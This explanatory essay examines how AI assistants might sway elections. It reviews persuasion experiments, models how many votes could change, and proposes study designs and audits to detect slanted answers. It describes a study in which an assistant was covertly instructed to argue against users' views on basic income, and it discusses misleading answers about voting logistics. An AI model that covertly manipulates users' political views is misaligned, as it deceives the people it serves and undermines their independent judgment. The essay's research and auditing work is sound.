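A shift in opinion doesn't always change a vote. A voter whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will probably still vote for the opponent. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. That could have made them more resistant than ordinary users, or more willing to engage with its arguments.

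### When nobody assigns the conversation

In experiments like these, researchers ensure that people have a persuasive conversation, but in ordinary use people decide whether to discuss politics, what to ask and when to stop. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how much this matters by giving 3,160 registered voters an assistant for everyday tasks.

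After four weeks, the researchers randomly chose 1,422 participants and instructed their assistant to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The assistant was to raise the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation about something like jobs or taxes. The others used the same assistant without this instruction, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

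| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

Hidden persuasion had little effect partly because basic income rarely came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations in the hidden-persuasion group, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though changes to the app midway through the study encouraged people to discuss the economy. The researchers had chosen basic income because it relates to many everyday subjects. Immigration came up in only 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, so an assistant would have even fewer natural opportunities to raise them.

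Rarity only partly explains why the hidden argument had less effect than the open conversation. Even among people who received the hidden argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The assistant also wrote less about basic income when the argument was hidden, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

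Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people in the other group may have seen the hidden argument weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, roughly twice the effect of the hidden argument on those who received it. The researchers had planned a later survey that could have tested this, but dropped it because the first effect was so small.

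People also noticed the hidden persuasion. They rated the assistant as somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Paid participants may tolerate such an assistant, but ordinary users can switch to another.

The experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to change many minds by inserting arguments into unrelated conversations. It provides much less evidence about whether AI would influence someone who photographs her ballot and asks for help, because she starts the conversation herself, wants guidance, and may vote a few minutes later.

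People who choose to discuss politics with an assistant may be harder or easier to persuade than people whom researchers assign to do so. Velez and colleagues argue that people who choose to are probably the most politically engaged, and that such people seldom change their minds. That seems likely for national politics, but in a judicial race the people who ask for help may be the ones with no opinion yet.

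Comparing users with non-users can badly overstate AI's influence, because people choose whether to ask. Suppose 60% of people who ask an assistant about a ballot measure vote for it, compared with 50% of everyone else. If 58% of those who asked already supported the measure before asking, their support rose by only two points, much less than the ten-point gap between the groups, and the campaign could have caused that rise too.

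### A toy calculation

An invented election with one million voters shows how much the answer depends on each assumption:

votes changed = voters × share who ask × net share of answers favouring one side × immediate effect × share of the effect left on voting day

The net share is the percentage of answers favouring one candidate minus the percentage favouring the other. The base case assumes that 8% of voters ask, the net share is 10%, a slanted answer changes four votes in 100, and a third of the effect lasts. That gives:

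1,000,000 × 0.08 × 0.10 × 0.04 × ⅓ ≈ 107 votes

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their base values.

| Assumption | Low value | Votes changed | High value | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who ask | 1% | 13 | 20% | 267 |
| Net share of answers favouring one side | 1% | 11 | 100% | 1,067 |
| Immediate effect, in votes per 100 | 1 | 27 | 12 | 320 |
| Share of the effect left on voting day | 10% | 32 | 100% | 320 |
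| All four together | Low values | 0.1 | High values | 24,000 |

The 8% comes from Pew's survey of US adults, and the 20% comes from a UK survey, reported by Anchor Change, around the 2026 Scottish election. The four votes in 100 and the one third come from Lin and colleagues, and the 12 votes in 100 come from Hackenburg and colleagues. The other values are guesses. A net share of 100% would mean that every answer favoured the same candidate, which might happen if a company instructed its assistant to favour that candidate.

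Treating a four-point shift in opinion as four votes in 100 probably overestimates how many votes would change in a presidential race, but it could underestimate the change on less familiar questions. In the experiment on basic income, the open conversation moved opinion by about 12% of the length of the scale but changed support for the monthly payment by 21 percentage points.

The base case changes about 0.01% of votes. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), give a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point for the effect of political advertising on vote choice. The share can be much larger for an obscure ballot measure. If 8% of voters ask about it with the ballot in front of them, the net share is 50%, and answers change 12 votes in 100 before the effect has time to fade, 4,800 votes change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one side and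 gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 9,600 votes, or almost one percentage point.

Wrong information about voting can make people lose their vote without changing their minds. If 8% of the million voters ask, half of them ask about logistics, and 5.9% of those answers could mislead, 2,360 people receive an answer that could mislead them. If a tenth of them act on it without discovering the mistake, 236 lose their vote. The effect on the result would be smaller, since the lost votes would probably come from both sides.

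Companies could use their own data to narrow much of the range in the table. The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 240,000. The share of voters who ask and the slant of the answers account for a factor of 2,000, and the strength and duration of the effect account for the other factor of 120. A company could have a model label whether each answer users received about an election favours a candidate, then publish the totals and estimate how often the labels are wrong. It would still need surveys to estimate the share of voters who ask from its data on users, and experiments to measure the effect of an answer.

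### Designs that could close the gap

A company could measure the effect of its own product by releasing a change to randomly chosen users first. For instance, half of the people who ask about voting could get an answer that begins with a link to their state's official voter guide. Public voter records in much of the United States show who voted, so researchers could compare turnout between the two groups. How each person voted is secret, so measuring persuasion would require a survey.

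The study would need fewer people if researchers assigned them to groups at the moment they ask. Suppose turnout is about 45% and the link raises it by one percentage point among those who ask. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If the company instead assigned all its users in advance and only 8% of them asked, the average effect would fall to 0.08 percentage points, and each group would need about six million people.

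Such a study creates a privacy risk because someone has to match political conversations to named voters. A data clean room like the one OpenAI used for job data would limit what researchers see, but the matched records would still exist while the study ran. The company should ask users for explicit consent, because few would expect a question about voter registration to be linked to their voting record. It should also test only changes that it could reasonably offer to everyone, which rules out giving half its users answers slanted towards one candidate.

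Researchers can avoid relying on the AI company by recruiting a panel and surveying its members before and after an election. They could encourage a random half to ask an AI assistant about an obscure ballot measure, letting them choose the assistant and the questions. Comparing everyone who was encouraged with everyone who wasn't would measure the effect of the encouragement without mistaking existing differences between people who like asking AI and those who don't for AI's influence.

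Velez and colleagues' experiment shows the drawbacks such a panel can have. They recruited through email addresses in voter files, so they knew each participant's party and voting history, and their research dashboard displayed conversation transcripts. Of the 4.97 million people they invited, 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000. Even with so many invitations, the experiment attracted unusually active voters. About 83% of its participants had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of registered voters in the three states.

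A panel could protect its members better by running the labelling model on their own devices. Researchers would receive the subject of each political conversation, its date and whether the answer favoured a side, but not the text. They could then link these labels to survey answers. However, they could check the labels only if some members agreed to share complete conversations, and those members might ask different questions from the rest.

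Repeated audits can be done without access to private conversations. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch hidden persuasion by sending an assistant the same prompts over time and checking whether its answers change. Auditors could choose prompts that match the published mix of real questions, so that common subjects count for more. They could also create test accounts with invented histories, such as a nurse who often asks about union rules or a farmer who asks about water rights, to catch slants that appear only when the assistant's memory is on.
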